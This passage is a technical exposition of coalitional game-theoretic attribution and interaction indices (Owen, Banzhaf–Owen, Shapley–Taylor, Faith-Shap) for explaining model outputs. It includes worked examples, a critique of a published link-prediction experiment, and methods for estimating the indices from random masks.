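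The two-step Shapley value, which Miroshnikov and colleagues also discuss, is another way to divide a union's share. It first gives each input its Shapley value in a game with only its own union, then divides the rest of the union's share equally. In the worked game, union A earns 1 by itself and 3/2 in the quotient game, so the eye and the hair each get an extra 1/4. This gives the hair 5/4, although it always adds exactly 1, which is what the Owen value gives it.

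### The Banzhaf–Owen value

Guillermo Owen later made the same change to the Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf–Owen value averages the same marginal contributions with equal weights:

$$BzOw_i = \frac{1}{2^{m-1}}\cdot\frac{1}{2^{|S_j|-1}}\sum_{R\subseteq M\setminus\{j\}}\;\sum_{T\subseteq S_j\setminus\{i\}}\Delta_i v(Q_R\cup T).$$

It corresponds to tossing a coin once for each other union and once for each other member of i's own union. The table compares the four values for the worked game.

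| Input | Shapley | Owen | Banzhaf | Banzhaf–Owen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (eye) | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 (hair) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (eye) | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 (nose) | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 5 (mouth) | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Grouping changes the sign of the eyes' Banzhaf values. It raises the share of contexts in which the nose and mouth are both present from a quarter to half.

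In the worked game, the Banzhaf–Owen values within each union add up to the union's Banzhaf value in the quotient game. By 2-efficiency, this equality holds for any union of two inputs, but it can fail for larger unions, just as 2-efficiency does not extend to merging three inputs at once. The symmetric coalitional Banzhaf value preserves the equality for unions of any size by using Banzhaf weights between unions and Shapley weights within them.

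Davila-Pena and colleagues use the Banzhaf–Owen value to measure how much each feature influences a classifier. They extend an earlier measure, which counts how often changing one feature flips the predicted class, to features that form unions. When the features and the prediction are all binary, the extended measure corresponds to the Banzhaf–Owen value. They consider the Shapley and Owen values suited to dividing a total, and the Banzhaf and Banzhaf–Owen values suited to ranking.

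All four columns contain scores for single inputs, so none of them measures an interaction, even though the scores change with the grouping. For example, the nose and mouth each have an Owen value of 1/2, but they would have the same values if they belonged to separate unions and each added 1/2 to the output.

### The Owen-value interaction index

In *An Extension of the Owen-Value Interaction Index*, Szczepański, Michalak and colleagues (2016) give a pairwise index for this setting, which they credit to a 2011 conference paper on games where players form unions and can cooperate only along the links of a graph. In *The interaction between two players in graph games*, Li and Li (2011) study games with the link restriction but no unions.

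Take an input i in union Sₓ and an input j in a different union S_y, and let s = |Sₓ| + |S_y| be the number of inputs in the two unions together. The Owen-value interaction index is

$$I_{Ow}(i,j) = \sum_{R\subseteq M\setminus\{x,y\}} \frac{1}{(m-1)\binom{m-2}{|R|}} \sum_{T\subseteq (S_x\cup S_y)\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{\Delta_{\{i,j\}}v(Q_R\cup T)}{(s-1)\binom{s-2}{|T|}}.$$

The index averages the joint effect of i and j over contexts in which the two unions containing them can be partly present, but every other union is either complete or absent. Each possible number of other unions present gets the same total weight, and so does each possible number of other inputs present from the pair's own unions.

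For the eyes, this leaves four contexts: none, {2}, {4,5} and {2,4,5}. The joint effects are −1, −1, +2 and +2, each with weight 1/4, so the index is +1/2. The four excluded contexts contain the nose or the mouth but not both, and the joint effect is −1 in each of them.

The Möbius form follows from the same argument as for the Shapley interaction index. For a set T that contains i and j, let a be the number of other unions with a member in T. Let b be the number of other members of T in the pair's own two unions. Then

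$$I_{Ow}(i,j) = \sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}\frac{m(T)}{(a+1)(b+1)}.$$

For the eyes, this is −1 + 3/2 = +1/2. For an eye and the nose, the large AND has one member in the remaining union (the other eye) and one more in the pair's own unions (the mouth), so the score is 3/4.

| Pair | Shapley | Banzhaf | Owen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two eyes | 0 | −1/4 | +1/2 |
| An eye and the nose, or an eye and the mouth | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
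| Nose and mouth | 1 | 3/4 | not defined |
| Eye 1 and hair | 0 | 0 | not defined |
| Hair and any other input | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three indices thus give the eyes three different answers. The choice between Shapley and Banzhaf weights is not what makes the Owen score positive, as a more general version of the index shows. Szczepański and colleagues define a family of coalitional-semivalue interaction indices, in which the user picks the weights for both levels:

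$$I_{\beta,\alpha}(i,j) = \sum_{k=0}^{m-2}\beta(k)\sum_{l=0}^{s-2}\alpha(l)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_{\{i,j\}}v(Q_{R_k}\cup T_l)\big].$$

Here β(k) is the probability that k other unions are present, and α(l) is the probability that l other inputs from the pair's own unions are present. R_k and T_l are random sets of those sizes. Under Banzhaf weights, a fair coin toss decides whether each other union, and each other input in the pair's own unions, is present. These weights replace the factor 1/((a + 1)(b + 1)) with 1/2^(a+b), which makes no difference when a and b are at most 1. Every pair in the worked game therefore has the same score under both sets of weights. The eyes score +1/2, which is positive because the nose is grouped with the mouth.

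An implementation of these indices should take its weights from the numbered definitions, because the table of weights in Szczepański and colleagues is wrong for the Owen value. It lists 1/(m − 1) and 1/(|Sₓ| − 1), which don't add up to 1, and the second is undefined for a union with one member. The correct weights are 1/m and 1/|Sₓ|, as Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues (2018) confirm in *Game-theoretic Network Centrality*, a review with several of the same authors. For the Owen-value interaction index, the weights are 1/(m − 1) and 1/(s − 1).

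### How much the grouping matters

With the eyes in separate unions, their score depends entirely on where the nose and mouth belong.

| Nose and mouth | a | b | Score of the eyes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Together, in a union without an eye | 1 | 0 | +1/2 |
| In two different unions without an eye | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One with an eye, the other in a union without one | 1 | 1 | −1/4 |
| Each in a union with an eye | 0 | 2 | 0 |

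An analyst can therefore make the interaction positive, zero or negative without changing the network or the picture. Naudot and colleagues point out that changing the partition changes the quotient game, so scores from different partitions are not directly comparable, and the same caution applies here. It is safest to fix the unions before looking at any scores, for a reason unrelated to the result, such as two columns encoding one category.

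The index equals the Shapley interaction index in two special cases. If every input is its own union, then b = 0 and a = |T| − 2, so each coefficient is divided by |T| − 1. If there are only two unions, then a = 0 and b = |T| − 2, which gives the same divisor.

The second case is surprising because dividing the inputs into two unions changes the Owen values but not the interaction scores between the unions. For example, if input 1 forms one union and the other four inputs form the second, the Owen values become (1, 1, 0, 1/2, 1/2), compared with Shapley values of (1/4, 1, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4).

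### Two inputs in the same union

The definition covers only pairs from different unions. Szczepański and colleagues want to suggest links between communities, so they don't need pairs within the same community. They say their formula for the network game would be almost the same for such pairs, but they don't give that version.

A natural version lets all other unions enter or stay out whole and lets the rest of the pair's own union vary, again with Shapley weights at both levels. Its Möbius form is

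$$\sum_{T\supseteq\{i,j\}}\frac{m(T)}{u_T\,(|S_x\cap T|-1)}.$$

The nose and mouth then score 3/3 = 1, and the first eye and the hair score 0. This version also satisfies the recursive axiom. With the mouth always present, the nose has an Owen value of 1, because three unions share the large AND, and the nose is the only member of its union left in it. With the mouth always absent, the nose's Owen value is 0. The difference is 1, and swapping the two inputs gives the same result. In general, fixing j leaves i's union with one fewer input and doesn't change the number of unions in T, so both orders give the formula above.

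### The recursive axiom fails between unions

Grabisch and Roubens derived the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices from their single-input values using the recursive axiom. Szczepański and colleagues leave an axiomatic characterization of their network measure to future work. The recursive axiom, a natural first step, doesn't work with the Owen value, as inputs 1 and 4 of the worked game show.

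With the nose (input 4) always present, the game contains an AND of inputs 1, 3 and 5 that is worth 3. These inputs lie in three different unions, so input 1 gets 1 from this AND and −1/2 from the smaller AND, for an Owen value of 1/2. With the nose always absent, only the −1/2 remains, so the difference between the two Owen values is 1.

The roles can also be exchanged. With the eye (input 1) always present, an AND of inputs 3, 4 and 5 is worth 3. These inputs lie in two unions, so each union gets 3/2, and the nose splits its union's share equally with the mouth and gets 3/4. With the eye absent, the nose gets 0. The difference is 3/4, which is also the Owen-value interaction index.

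The axiom would require the pair's score to be both 1 and 3/4, so no index that gives single inputs their Owen values can satisfy it, whatever its weights. The two differences are unequal because fixing the nose leaves another member of its union in the AND, while fixing the eye leaves none of its union there.

The index does have a recursive structure if one first combines the pair's two unions. Tarkowski and colleagues use the merger rule behind the alternative recursive axiom to describe Guillermo Owen's co-value as the merged player's Shapley value minus the values of i without j and of j without i. Doing the same with Owen values requires choosing a union for the merged player. If that union contains all members of both original unions, the result is exactly the Owen-value interaction index.

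For inputs 1 and 4, the unions are then {[14], 2, 5} and {3}. The merged player has an Owen value of −1/2 + 3/4 = 1/4. Input 1 has a value of −1/2 without input 4, and input 4 has a value of 0 without input 1. Subtracting these from 1/4 gives the expected 3/4. The recursive axiom also holds in this combined partition, because the two inputs are in the same union.

An axiomatic derivation could start from this fact, but, awkwardly, no single list of Owen values would be the basis for all the interaction scores. The score for inputs 1 and 4 uses Owen values for the partition {1,2,4,5}, {3}, while the score for the eyes uses those for {1,2,3}, {4,5}, and none of these partitions is the one the analyst chose.

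Owen values within a union add up to the union's value in the quotient game, but this property doesn't carry over to the interaction index either. The scores of all pairs between two unions need not add up to the interaction between those unions. In an AND of four inputs with unions {1,2} and {3,4}, for example, each of the four pairs between the unions scores 1/3, for a total of 4/3. The quotient game is an AND of two players, whose interaction is 1.

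The definition would give the correct total if it drew a random set from each union separately, with that union's own Shapley weights, instead of pooling the other members of the two unions. If T has p members in one union and q in the other, its coefficient is then divided by (a + 1)pq. Each pair in the example scores 1/4, and the total is 1. The scores in the worked game stay the same. This version seems preferable for someone who reports Owen values alongside interactions, because the scores for inputs and unions are then consistent at both levels. Its scores also depend on the grouping when there are only two unions.

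### A test on social networks

Szczepański and colleagues tested the index by predicting missing links between communities in graphs of people, books or teams. The test involved no neural network. The players are the nodes, the unions are the communities, and the value of a set of nodes is the number of nodes outside the set that have a neighbour in it.

In this game, two unlinked nodes have a negative joint effect if they share a neighbour that no other node in the context reaches, because each makes the other's contact with that neighbour redundant. A more negative score therefore means the nodes are more similar, which makes them better candidates for a link.

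The experiment used eight networks with 16 to 198 nodes. An algorithm divided each network into communities, and the researchers hid 10% of the links between communities at random. They scored all unlinked pairs from different communities and measured how well the hidden links ranked using the AUC, the probability that a hidden link ranks above a pair that was never linked, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. They repeated this 100 times and compared the index with six other measures based on the nodes' neighbours. One of them, resource allocation, adds up 1/d over all common neighbours, where d is the neighbour's number of links.

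| Network | Communities | Owen index | Shapley index | Resource allocation | Best of the six rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tribes | 3 | 0.754 | 0.438 | 0.579 | 0.658 |
| Taro | 5 | 0.573 | 0.483 | 0.394 | 0.571 |
| Zachary | 4 | 0.703 | 0.628 | 0.684 | 0.684 |
| Terrorists | 5 | 0.834 | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| Surfers | 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.770 | 0.797 |
| Polbooks | 4 | 0.806 | 0.783 | 0.789 | 0.789 |
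| Football | 10 | 0.403 | 0.346 | 0.365 | 0.388 |
| Jazz | 4 | 0.962 | 0.918 | 0.928 | 0.928 |

The Owen index has the highest AUC on all eight networks, although its lead on Taro is only 0.002. On Football, every measure does worse than guessing. With 20% of the links hidden, the Owen index leads on every network except Football, where it scores 0.351 and the best rival scores 0.365. Its performance drops considerably on every network if the game counts nodes two or more steps away. Szczepański and colleagues suggest that almost every node can then reach many communities, so the index no longer distinguishes between them.

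These results conflict with the definition of the index, even though they appear to favor it. Surfers has only two communities, and with two unions the Owen-value interaction index equals the Shapley interaction index in any game. The two columns should therefore agree on Surfers, but the values are 0.881 and 0.731. Averages over 100 repetitions are unlikely to differ that much by chance.

The Shapley column has a similar problem. For two unlinked nodes, a common neighbour with d links contributes −1 to the joint effect only if neither it nor any of its d − 2 other neighbours is in the context. Under Shapley weights, the probability that all d − 1 of these nodes are absent is 1/d. The Shapley interaction index is therefore the resource-allocation score with a minus sign, and the two should rank pairs identically on every network. But their AUCs on Tribes are 0.438 and 0.579.

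The published procedure for computing the Owen index also doesn't match the definition. For three nodes in a row, each in its own community, the joint effect of the two end nodes is −1 when the middle node is absent and 0 when it is present, so the index is −1/2. The procedure gives −1/4 because it uses the wrong divisor for common neighbours outside the pair's communities. This error alone probably doesn't explain the gap on Surfers, where no common neighbour lies outside the two communities and the procedure merely uses 1/(d − 1) instead of 1/d.

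Something in the experiment evidently did not follow the definitions, so the table is not reliable evidence that the Owen-value interaction index is better than the Shapley interaction index, even for social networks. The score that Szczepański and colleagues computed may well be a good predictor of links between communities.

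## What each index guarantees and what it gives up

The social-network experiment can't show which index is better, but we can still compare their formal properties. The table does this for the four interaction indices defined so far.

| Property | Shapley | Banzhaf | Weighted Banzhaf | Owen-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dummy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
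| Symmetry | yes | yes | only if all inputs share one p | no |
| Recursive axiom | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Efficiency over single inputs | yes | no | no | yes |
| Efficiency over all sets | no | no | no | no |
| 2-efficiency for sets | no | yes | only at p = 1/2 | no |
| Free parameters | none | none | p, or one p for each input | none besides the partition |
| Needs a partition | no | no | no | yes |

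The results in the Shapley and Banzhaf columns are established. Most come from Grabisch and Roubens, and Tsai and colleagues tabulate nearly the same list. The other two columns follow from the formulas. When all inputs share a single p, the weighted Banzhaf interaction is what Fujimoto and colleagues call a cardinal-probabilistic interaction index. These indices average the discrete derivative with weights that depend only on the sizes of the sets, so they are linear and symmetric and give 0 to any pair that contains a dummy. The recursive axiom holds because fixing one input as present or absent doesn't change the probabilities of the others.

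The Owen-value interaction index does not satisfy symmetry. In an AND of four inputs with the unions {1,2}, {3} and {4}, all four inputs play the same role, but the pair {3,4} scores 1/2 and the pair {1,3} scores 1/4.

### The argument for efficiency

Efficiency is the usual reason for preferring Shapley-based scores to Banzhaf scores. The argument goes like this:

1. An explanation should account for the whole output, meaning the difference v(N) − v(∅) between the intact and the fully masked input.
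2. Scores account for this difference only if they add up to it.
3. Only the scores of an efficient index add up to it in every game.

An explanation should therefore use an efficient index. Tsai and colleagues defend the second premise by pointing out that a fixed total lets us read each score as the share of the output that a set contributes. They argue that the scores can become quite unintuitive without a fixed total.

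The argument would also rule out the Shapley interaction index. In the worked game, v(N) − v(∅) is 3, but the Shapley interaction scores of all nonempty sets add up to 17 and the Banzhaf scores to 14.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, show what this excess does to a simple model, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃. They would expect each input to score 1 and each of the three pairs to score c/3. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2, and the Banzhaf interaction index gives the same. One can restore the correct total by subtracting half of each pair's score from the Shapley values of its two members. This leaves each input with 1 − c/6, so for c above 6 every input appears to be harmful by itself, although each one adds 1 by itself. (Their text gives 1 − c/3, which doesn't restore the total.)

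The Shapley interaction index does satisfy a weaker kind of efficiency. By the recursive axiom, the score of {i,j} is the Shapley value of j with i always present, minus its value with i always absent. Each of these two lists of Shapley values has a known total, so the pair scores of any input i satisfy

$$\sum_{j\neq i} I(\{i,j\}) = \big[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\big] - \big[v(\{i\})-v(\emptyset)\big].$$

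The right-hand side is the effect of i in the intact input minus its effect when everything else is masked. In the worked game, an eye adds 2 to the intact picture and nothing to an empty one, and its four Shapley pair scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to the difference of 2. Its Banzhaf pair scores add up to 1.25, which has no such interpretation. This is a reason to use the Shapley interaction index to measure how much of an input's effect depends on its partners, even though the index's scores don't divide up the output.

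### Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap

Dhamdhere and colleagues replace the recursive axiom with efficiency over all scored sets. The user chooses a largest set size k, and the Shapley–Taylor index is

$$I_k(S) = \begin{cases} m(S) & \text{if } |S|<k,\\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\dfrac{\Delta_S v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}} & \text{if } |S|=k. \end{cases}$$

For a set S of the largest size, k, the index averages the joint effect of S over all orderings of the inputs, measuring it each time in the context of the inputs that come before every member of S. In Möbius terms, each set smaller than k keeps its own coefficient, and any larger set's coefficient is split equally among its subsets of size k. This counts each coefficient exactly once, so the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).

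Many indices satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency, so Dhamdhere and colleagues add the interaction distribution axiom to single out theirs. For an AND of the inputs in T, the axiom requires a score of 0 for every proper subset of T with fewer than k inputs.

The Shapley–Taylor index is named after the Taylor series of the multilinear extension. The scores of the smaller sets are the extension's derivatives at the fully masked input, and the scores of the largest sets make up the remainder. For pairs, the remainder averages the derivative along the diagonal of the cube with weight 2(1 − λ), whereas the chaining interaction index uses 2λ. Shapley–Taylor therefore gives the most weight to heavily masked inputs, which are least like the network's training data.

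Faith-Shap is also efficient. The table compares the indices for sets of up to two inputs on three games: the worked game, a majority vote among three inputs (like the three large members in Nassau County), and the team of eleven people, with 0.1 subtracted for each pair.

| Score | Shapley | Banzhaf | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked game, one eye | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0 | −0.6 |
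| Worked game, both eyes | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Majority, one input | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Majority, a pair | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Team, one person | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Team, a pair | 0 | −0.114 | +0.1 | −0.091 |

On the majority vote, the two efficient indices split the output differently: Shapley–Taylor assigns all of it to the pairs, and Faith-Shap assigns all of it to the single inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues prefer Shapley–Taylor, their own index, because a majority is "all about interaction", and they find it strange that the Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0. But a pair's joint effect is +1 without the third voter and −1 with it, and these cancel, as they did in Nassau County. Shapley–Taylor gets +1/3 because it gives the +1 twice the weight of the −1.

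In a majority vote, the sum of the Shapley interaction scores of all sets grows without limit in magnitude as the number of voters increases, and its sign keeps alternating, even though the output never exceeds 1.

Shapley–Taylor gives pairs the wrong sign on the team game. The joint effect of two people is −0.1 whenever at least two others are present. But a person working alone earns nothing, so Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, and efficiency then requires the 55 pairs to share the entire payoff of 5.5, or +0.1 each. If the joint effect is −0.2 instead, the full team earns nothing and every Shapley–Taylor score is 0. Efficiency fixes the total of the scores but puts very little constraint on how that total is divided among sets. Tsai and colleagues seem right to blame the interaction distribution axiom, since Faith-Shap is also efficient and gets the sign right.

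### The reply from the Banzhaf side

Under the first premise, only one difference between two outputs needs explaining. But the network also has an output for every other mask, and scores with the correct total can predict those outputs badly. In the worked game, the Faith-Shap fit is exact for the complete face but has its largest error when just one facial feature is missing. Faith-Banzhaf has an error on the complete face, but from it the user can at least see that pairs cannot explain the picture.

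The second premise is also too narrow, because scores can account for an output without simply adding up to it. For example, the mean output plus the sum of the Banzhaf scores, each divided by 2^|S|, equals v(N) exactly. As for the third premise, the Möbius coefficients add up to v(N) − v(∅) without any averaging over contexts, so efficiency is easy to obtain when all sets are included. It is harder to keep the total correct when the explanation includes only small sets.

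Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, give a positive case for the Banzhaf interaction index. They prove that it is the only index that satisfies symmetry, 2-efficiency for sets and two further conditions:

- **Limit condition.** The set of all inputs gets its own Möbius coefficient, m(N).
- **Monotonicity.** If the joint effect of S is at least as large in one model as in another in every context, and larger in some context, then S scores higher in the first model. If the joint effects are equal everywhere, so are the scores.

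Linearity and the dummy axiom are missing from the list because the other properties imply them. Patel and colleagues consider monotonicity more natural for explaining models, since a stronger effect should get a higher score.

They use monotonicity against Shapley–Taylor. In the model c·x₁x₂x₃, inputs 1 and 2 have a joint effect of c when input 3 is present. Shapley–Taylor gives the pair c/3 if the user asks for sets of up to two inputs, but 0 if the user asks for sets of up to three, however large c is. The Banzhaf score is c/2 either way. (Their text says c, but their formula gives c/2.)

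The Shapley interaction index is also monotone, because it gives every context a positive weight. It is symmetric and satisfies the limit condition too. The weighted Banzhaf interaction has the same three properties for any single p strictly between 0 and 1. Of the four properties, only the set version of 2-efficiency distinguishes the Banzhaf interaction index from these two, so the case for the Banzhaf index depends on how much mergers matter.

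Patel and colleagues illustrate the property with a film review. One parser keeps "isn't" and "absolutely" whole, and another splits them into "is", "n't", "absolut" and "ely". Patel and colleagues say that the scores of "is" and "n't" must add up to the score of "isn't". The axiom guarantees this only if the parsers differ on that word alone, but they also differ on "absolutely".

Suppose the output is 1 when both words are complete and 0 otherwise. With whole words, "isn't" has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. When both words are split in two, "is" and "n't" have values of 1/8 each, which add up to only 1/4. The total interaction between the words stays the same, because one can apply the axiom once to each word. It is 1 for the whole words, and after the split, the four pairs that join a piece of one word to a piece of the other have interactions of 1/4 each, which add up to 1.

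With Shapley scores, by contrast, the pieces "is" and "n't" get 1/4 each, which adds up to the correct total of 1/2, but the four pairs get 1/3 each, for an incorrect total of 4/3. In this example, the Banzhaf index is better for mainly reporting interactions, and the Shapley value is better for reporting single words.

Patel and colleagues also answer the demand for efficiency directly. They write that Shapley-based methods divide up the output, whereas their index measures the rate at which inputs change it, much like gradient-based explanations. They tie this distinction to the limit condition, which isn't enough to support it because it fixes the score of only one set. In the worked game that score is 0, since no AND contains all five inputs.

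Still, the distinction between a share and a rate is a good reply to the first premise. A bank that has to tell an applicant how much each reason lowered her score needs shares, so it has a strong reason to keep efficiency. An engineer who wants to predict what happens when two patches disappear needs a rate, and rates need not add up to the output.

### Five patches that show the same thing

The table of axioms doesn't show a drawback that appears when inputs are redundant. Suppose an output is 1 when input a and at least one of k interchangeable copies of b are present, and 0 otherwise. Input a could be the word "dog" in a caption, and the copies could be k neighbouring image patches, each showing enough of the dog for the network to recognize it.

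The word and one of these patches have a joint effect of 1 when the other k − 1 patches are all masked, and 0 when any of them is visible. The Shapley interaction index gives the first case a weight of 1/k, and the Banzhaf interaction index gives it a weight of 1/2^(k − 1).

| Copies | Shapley | Banzhaf | Weighted, p = 0.3 | Weighted, p = 0.7 | Copies grouped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
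| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 0.24 | 0.008 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.000002 | 0.001 | 0.0000000001 | 1 |

With five patches, the Shapley score of each pair is 0.2 and the Banzhaf score is 0.0625. If another word in the caption interacts with a single unique patch, and that interaction is worth 0.1, the Shapley index ranks the dog first and the Banzhaf index ranks it second. The single scores don't show this difference, because each dog patch's Shapley value (1/30) is close to its Banzhaf value (1/32).

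This is a practical problem for images because neighbouring patches often overlap in content. A finer grid makes it worse. Dividing each of the five patches into four gives 20 copies if every piece still shows enough of the dog, and the Banzhaf score almost disappears. A user who looks at the strongest pairs could conclude that the network doesn't connect the word with the animal.

The five Shapley scores must add up to 1 because the word adds 1 to the intact picture and nothing when it is alone. The five Banzhaf scores add up to only 0.31. This doesn't violate 2-efficiency, which covers only two inputs at a time, but it is a limitation for an index valued mainly for its behaviour under mergers. With two copies, the Banzhaf scores do add up to 1.

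Raising p keeps the masked pictures realistic but shrinks the scores for redundant patches even further, which makes redundant objects harder to find. At p = 0.7, a mask almost always leaves another dog patch visible, so the pair's score is 0.008.

The small Banzhaf score correctly describes a single patch, which hardly matters when about half of the other patches are visible and doesn't matter at all in the intact picture. But most people reading an explanation want to know about the dog. Grouping the five patches into a single input answers that question. The game then has only two players, and the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both give 1.

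With the word in one union and the patches in the other, the Owen-value interaction index equals the Shapley interaction index, so each pair still scores 0.2. Getting a score of 1 requires computing the interaction between the two unions in the quotient game. Both methods require someone to decide which patches belong together before seeing the scores.

### Equal roles and unequal scores

A drawback of grouping is that the Owen values depend on the chosen unions. For an AND of three equally necessary inputs, the unions {1,2} and {3} give Owen values of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Moving input 2 to the other union changes them to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, although the network is the same.

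In Naudot and colleagues' example of a majority vote among three inputs with the same unions, the Owen values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Input 3 gets 0 because inputs 1 and 2 always join a coalition together when it is scored, and they have a majority without it.

The defence is that the grouping gives information about the inputs. If inputs 1 and 2 are two halves of one measurement, they are a single piece of evidence, and counting them twice would be a mistake. The Owen value also treats unions fairly, because two unions with the same role get the same total. Naudot and colleagues point out that the names of the inputs still don't matter, as long as any renaming is applied to the partition too.

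However, the scores depend on how the analyst partitions the inputs. In the majority vote, input 3's score of 0 would make sense for a real committee. If two of the three large members in Nassau County always vote together, the third has no power. But a network can be evaluated with any mask, including those that separate inputs 1 and 2. When exactly one of them is visible, masking input 3 changes the output, and a score of 0 doesn't reflect this.

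The defence therefore works when the groups reflect which inputs are actually present or missing together. If one sensor supplies both measurements and they always fail together, the masks that separate them describe situations that never happen, so it is reasonable to leave those masks out. The defence is much weaker when the analyst groups inputs because they are correlated or have similar meanings, since one of them may well be missing or wrong while the other is fine. In that case, the ordinary Shapley or Banzhaf scores should appear next to the grouped ones so that readers can see what the partition changes.

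### What *Dimensions of Power* proves and recommends

Naudot and colleagues compare the values for single inputs and for groups on seven properties. Four are classical: efficiency, symmetry, a score of 0 for inputs that never change the output, and independence from the inputs' names. The Banzhaf value fails only efficiency, and the Owen value fails only symmetry. Naudot and colleagues mostly cite older proofs for the properties that hold and give counterexamples, such as the majority vote above, for those that fail.

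The other three properties come from research on explainable AI. "Success" requires that at least one input gets a nonzero score unless v is zero everywhere. "Counterfactuality" requires each input's score to have the same sign as the change that input makes to the intact output. The quantitative version requires the score to equal that change. In general, the Shapley, Banzhaf and Owen values satisfy none of the three.

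In a game with three inputs where the output is 0 when all or none are present and 1 otherwise, every input has a Banzhaf value of 0, because each raises the output in one context, lowers it in another and has no effect in the remaining two. The Banzhaf value also violates counterfactuality in the worked game, where an eye has a value of −1/8 even though masking it in the intact picture lowers the output from 3 to 1.

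All three values satisfy success if adding inputs never lowers the output, and they also satisfy counterfactuality if adding an input always raises it. Neither result helps much with neural networks, where adding an input often lowers the output. Only the leave-one-out score, v(N) − v(N∖{i}), always satisfies both versions of counterfactuality, and it does so by definition.

Naudot and colleagues leave the choice of index to the user and advise deciding first what counts as a player: a single input, a group of inputs, or only the number of inputs present. A group should count as one player only if it is a real unit that people would interpret or remove together. In their fraud-detection example, which uses synthetic data, a location mismatch, a foreign IP address and a VPN are all signs of a suspicious login. A score for the group measures how much the login evidence matters, while Owen values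 also divide the credit among the three signals.

The choice of index depends on which properties matter for the task. The leave-one-out score may be best for someone who will act on one feature, for example by removing it, while the Shapley or Banzhaf value can give a broader picture. It can also help to check whether the top-ranked feature changes under another index and, if it does, to work out what each index measures before relying on either.

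This advice needs an extra step for interactions, because the survey's group scores measure what a group contributes, not how its members interact. Leave-one-out can be extended to pairs by measuring their joint effect in the intact input. For the two eyes, this effect is positive, unlike their Shapley and Banzhaf scores. Calculating it takes only four outputs, so an analyst can easily check the sign of a pair's interaction before acting on it.

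## Computing the indices for models with many inputs

Computing the joint effect of two inputs in the intact picture takes four model outputs, but an exact Shapley or Banzhaf score averages this effect over every context and needs all 2ⁿ outputs for n inputs. At 1,000 model runs per second, 20 inputs take about 17 minutes and 30 inputs take 12 days. Baniecki and colleagues also explain a larger version of CLIP, which divides a picture into 196 patches. Adding 30 text tokens gives 226 players, with about 10⁶⁸ coalitions and 25,425 pairs to score.

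The Shapley–Owen index takes even more computation because the payoff of each coalition is a variance, and estimating each variance requires a block of model runs. Earlier programs for the Shapley effects went through every ordering of the inputs. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* instead estimates each coalition's payoff once and works from the Möbius coefficients, which reduces the number of blocks from n!·n to 2ⁿ, or from about 36 million to 1,024 for ten inputs. The practical limit is still about 20 inputs, even for a model that runs almost instantly.

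### Estimating Banzhaf interactions from random masks

The obvious way to estimate Banzhaf interactions is one pair at a time. For each pair, one tosses a coin for every other input to decide whether to include it, runs the model on the four coalitions needed to compute the joint effect, and averages the results over many such contexts. With 1,000 contexts per pair, the 25,425 pairs would take about 100 million runs.

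It is much cheaper to use the same masks for every pair. One tosses a coin for each of the n inputs, records the output, and repeats this m times. For any pair, the masks then fall into four groups of about m/4 each, and the estimate combines the groups' mean outputs:

$$\hat I_B(\{i,j\}) = \bar v_{\text{both}} - \bar v_{i\text{ only}} - \bar v_{j\text{ only}} + \bar v_{\text{neither}}.$$

This works because the coin tosses are independent. Whether i and j are present doesn't affect which other inputs are present, so all four groups contain the same mix of contexts, apart from chance differences. The same holds if each input stays with a probability p other than 1/2, but the result is then the weighted Banzhaf interaction.

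Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, analyse this kind of reuse for single players, estimating each player's score as the mean output with the player minus the mean output without it. The number of runs needed to get every score within a given error grows only with log n. Sampling separately for each player multiplies that number by n.

With m random masks, the standard error of a pair's score is about 4σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the output across masks. In the worked game σ is 0.83, so with 1,000 masks the eyes' score of −0.25 has a standard error of 0.10. Much of this noise comes from inputs outside the pair, such as the hair.

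Fitting a quadratic to the same masks by least squares removes most of that noise, because only the part of the output that the quadratic can't fit still contributes to it. The quadratic's pair coefficients approach the Banzhaf interactions as the number of masks grows. For the eyes, the standard error drops to about 0.05, and plain averaging would need four times as many masks to match that.

However, the fit needs at least as many masks as it has coefficients, which is 25,652 for 226 inputs. Baniecki and colleagues suggest fitting fewer pairs, for example only those among the 72 tokens with the highest individual scores (2,556 pairs) or only those that join a patch to a word (5,880 pairs). Leaving out some pairs doesn't bias the others as long as the fit keeps the constant and all single-input terms. But selecting tokens by their individual scores can miss strong interactions such as parity,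 where each input's Banzhaf value is 0.

Even with good estimates, a list of the strongest pairs needs some caution, because the largest of the 25,425 estimates would typically be about four standard errors from zero even if no pairs interacted. For an interaction of 0.01σ, plain averaging takes 160,000 masks just to reduce the standard error to the size of the interaction.

### Why Shapley weights don't allow the same shortcut

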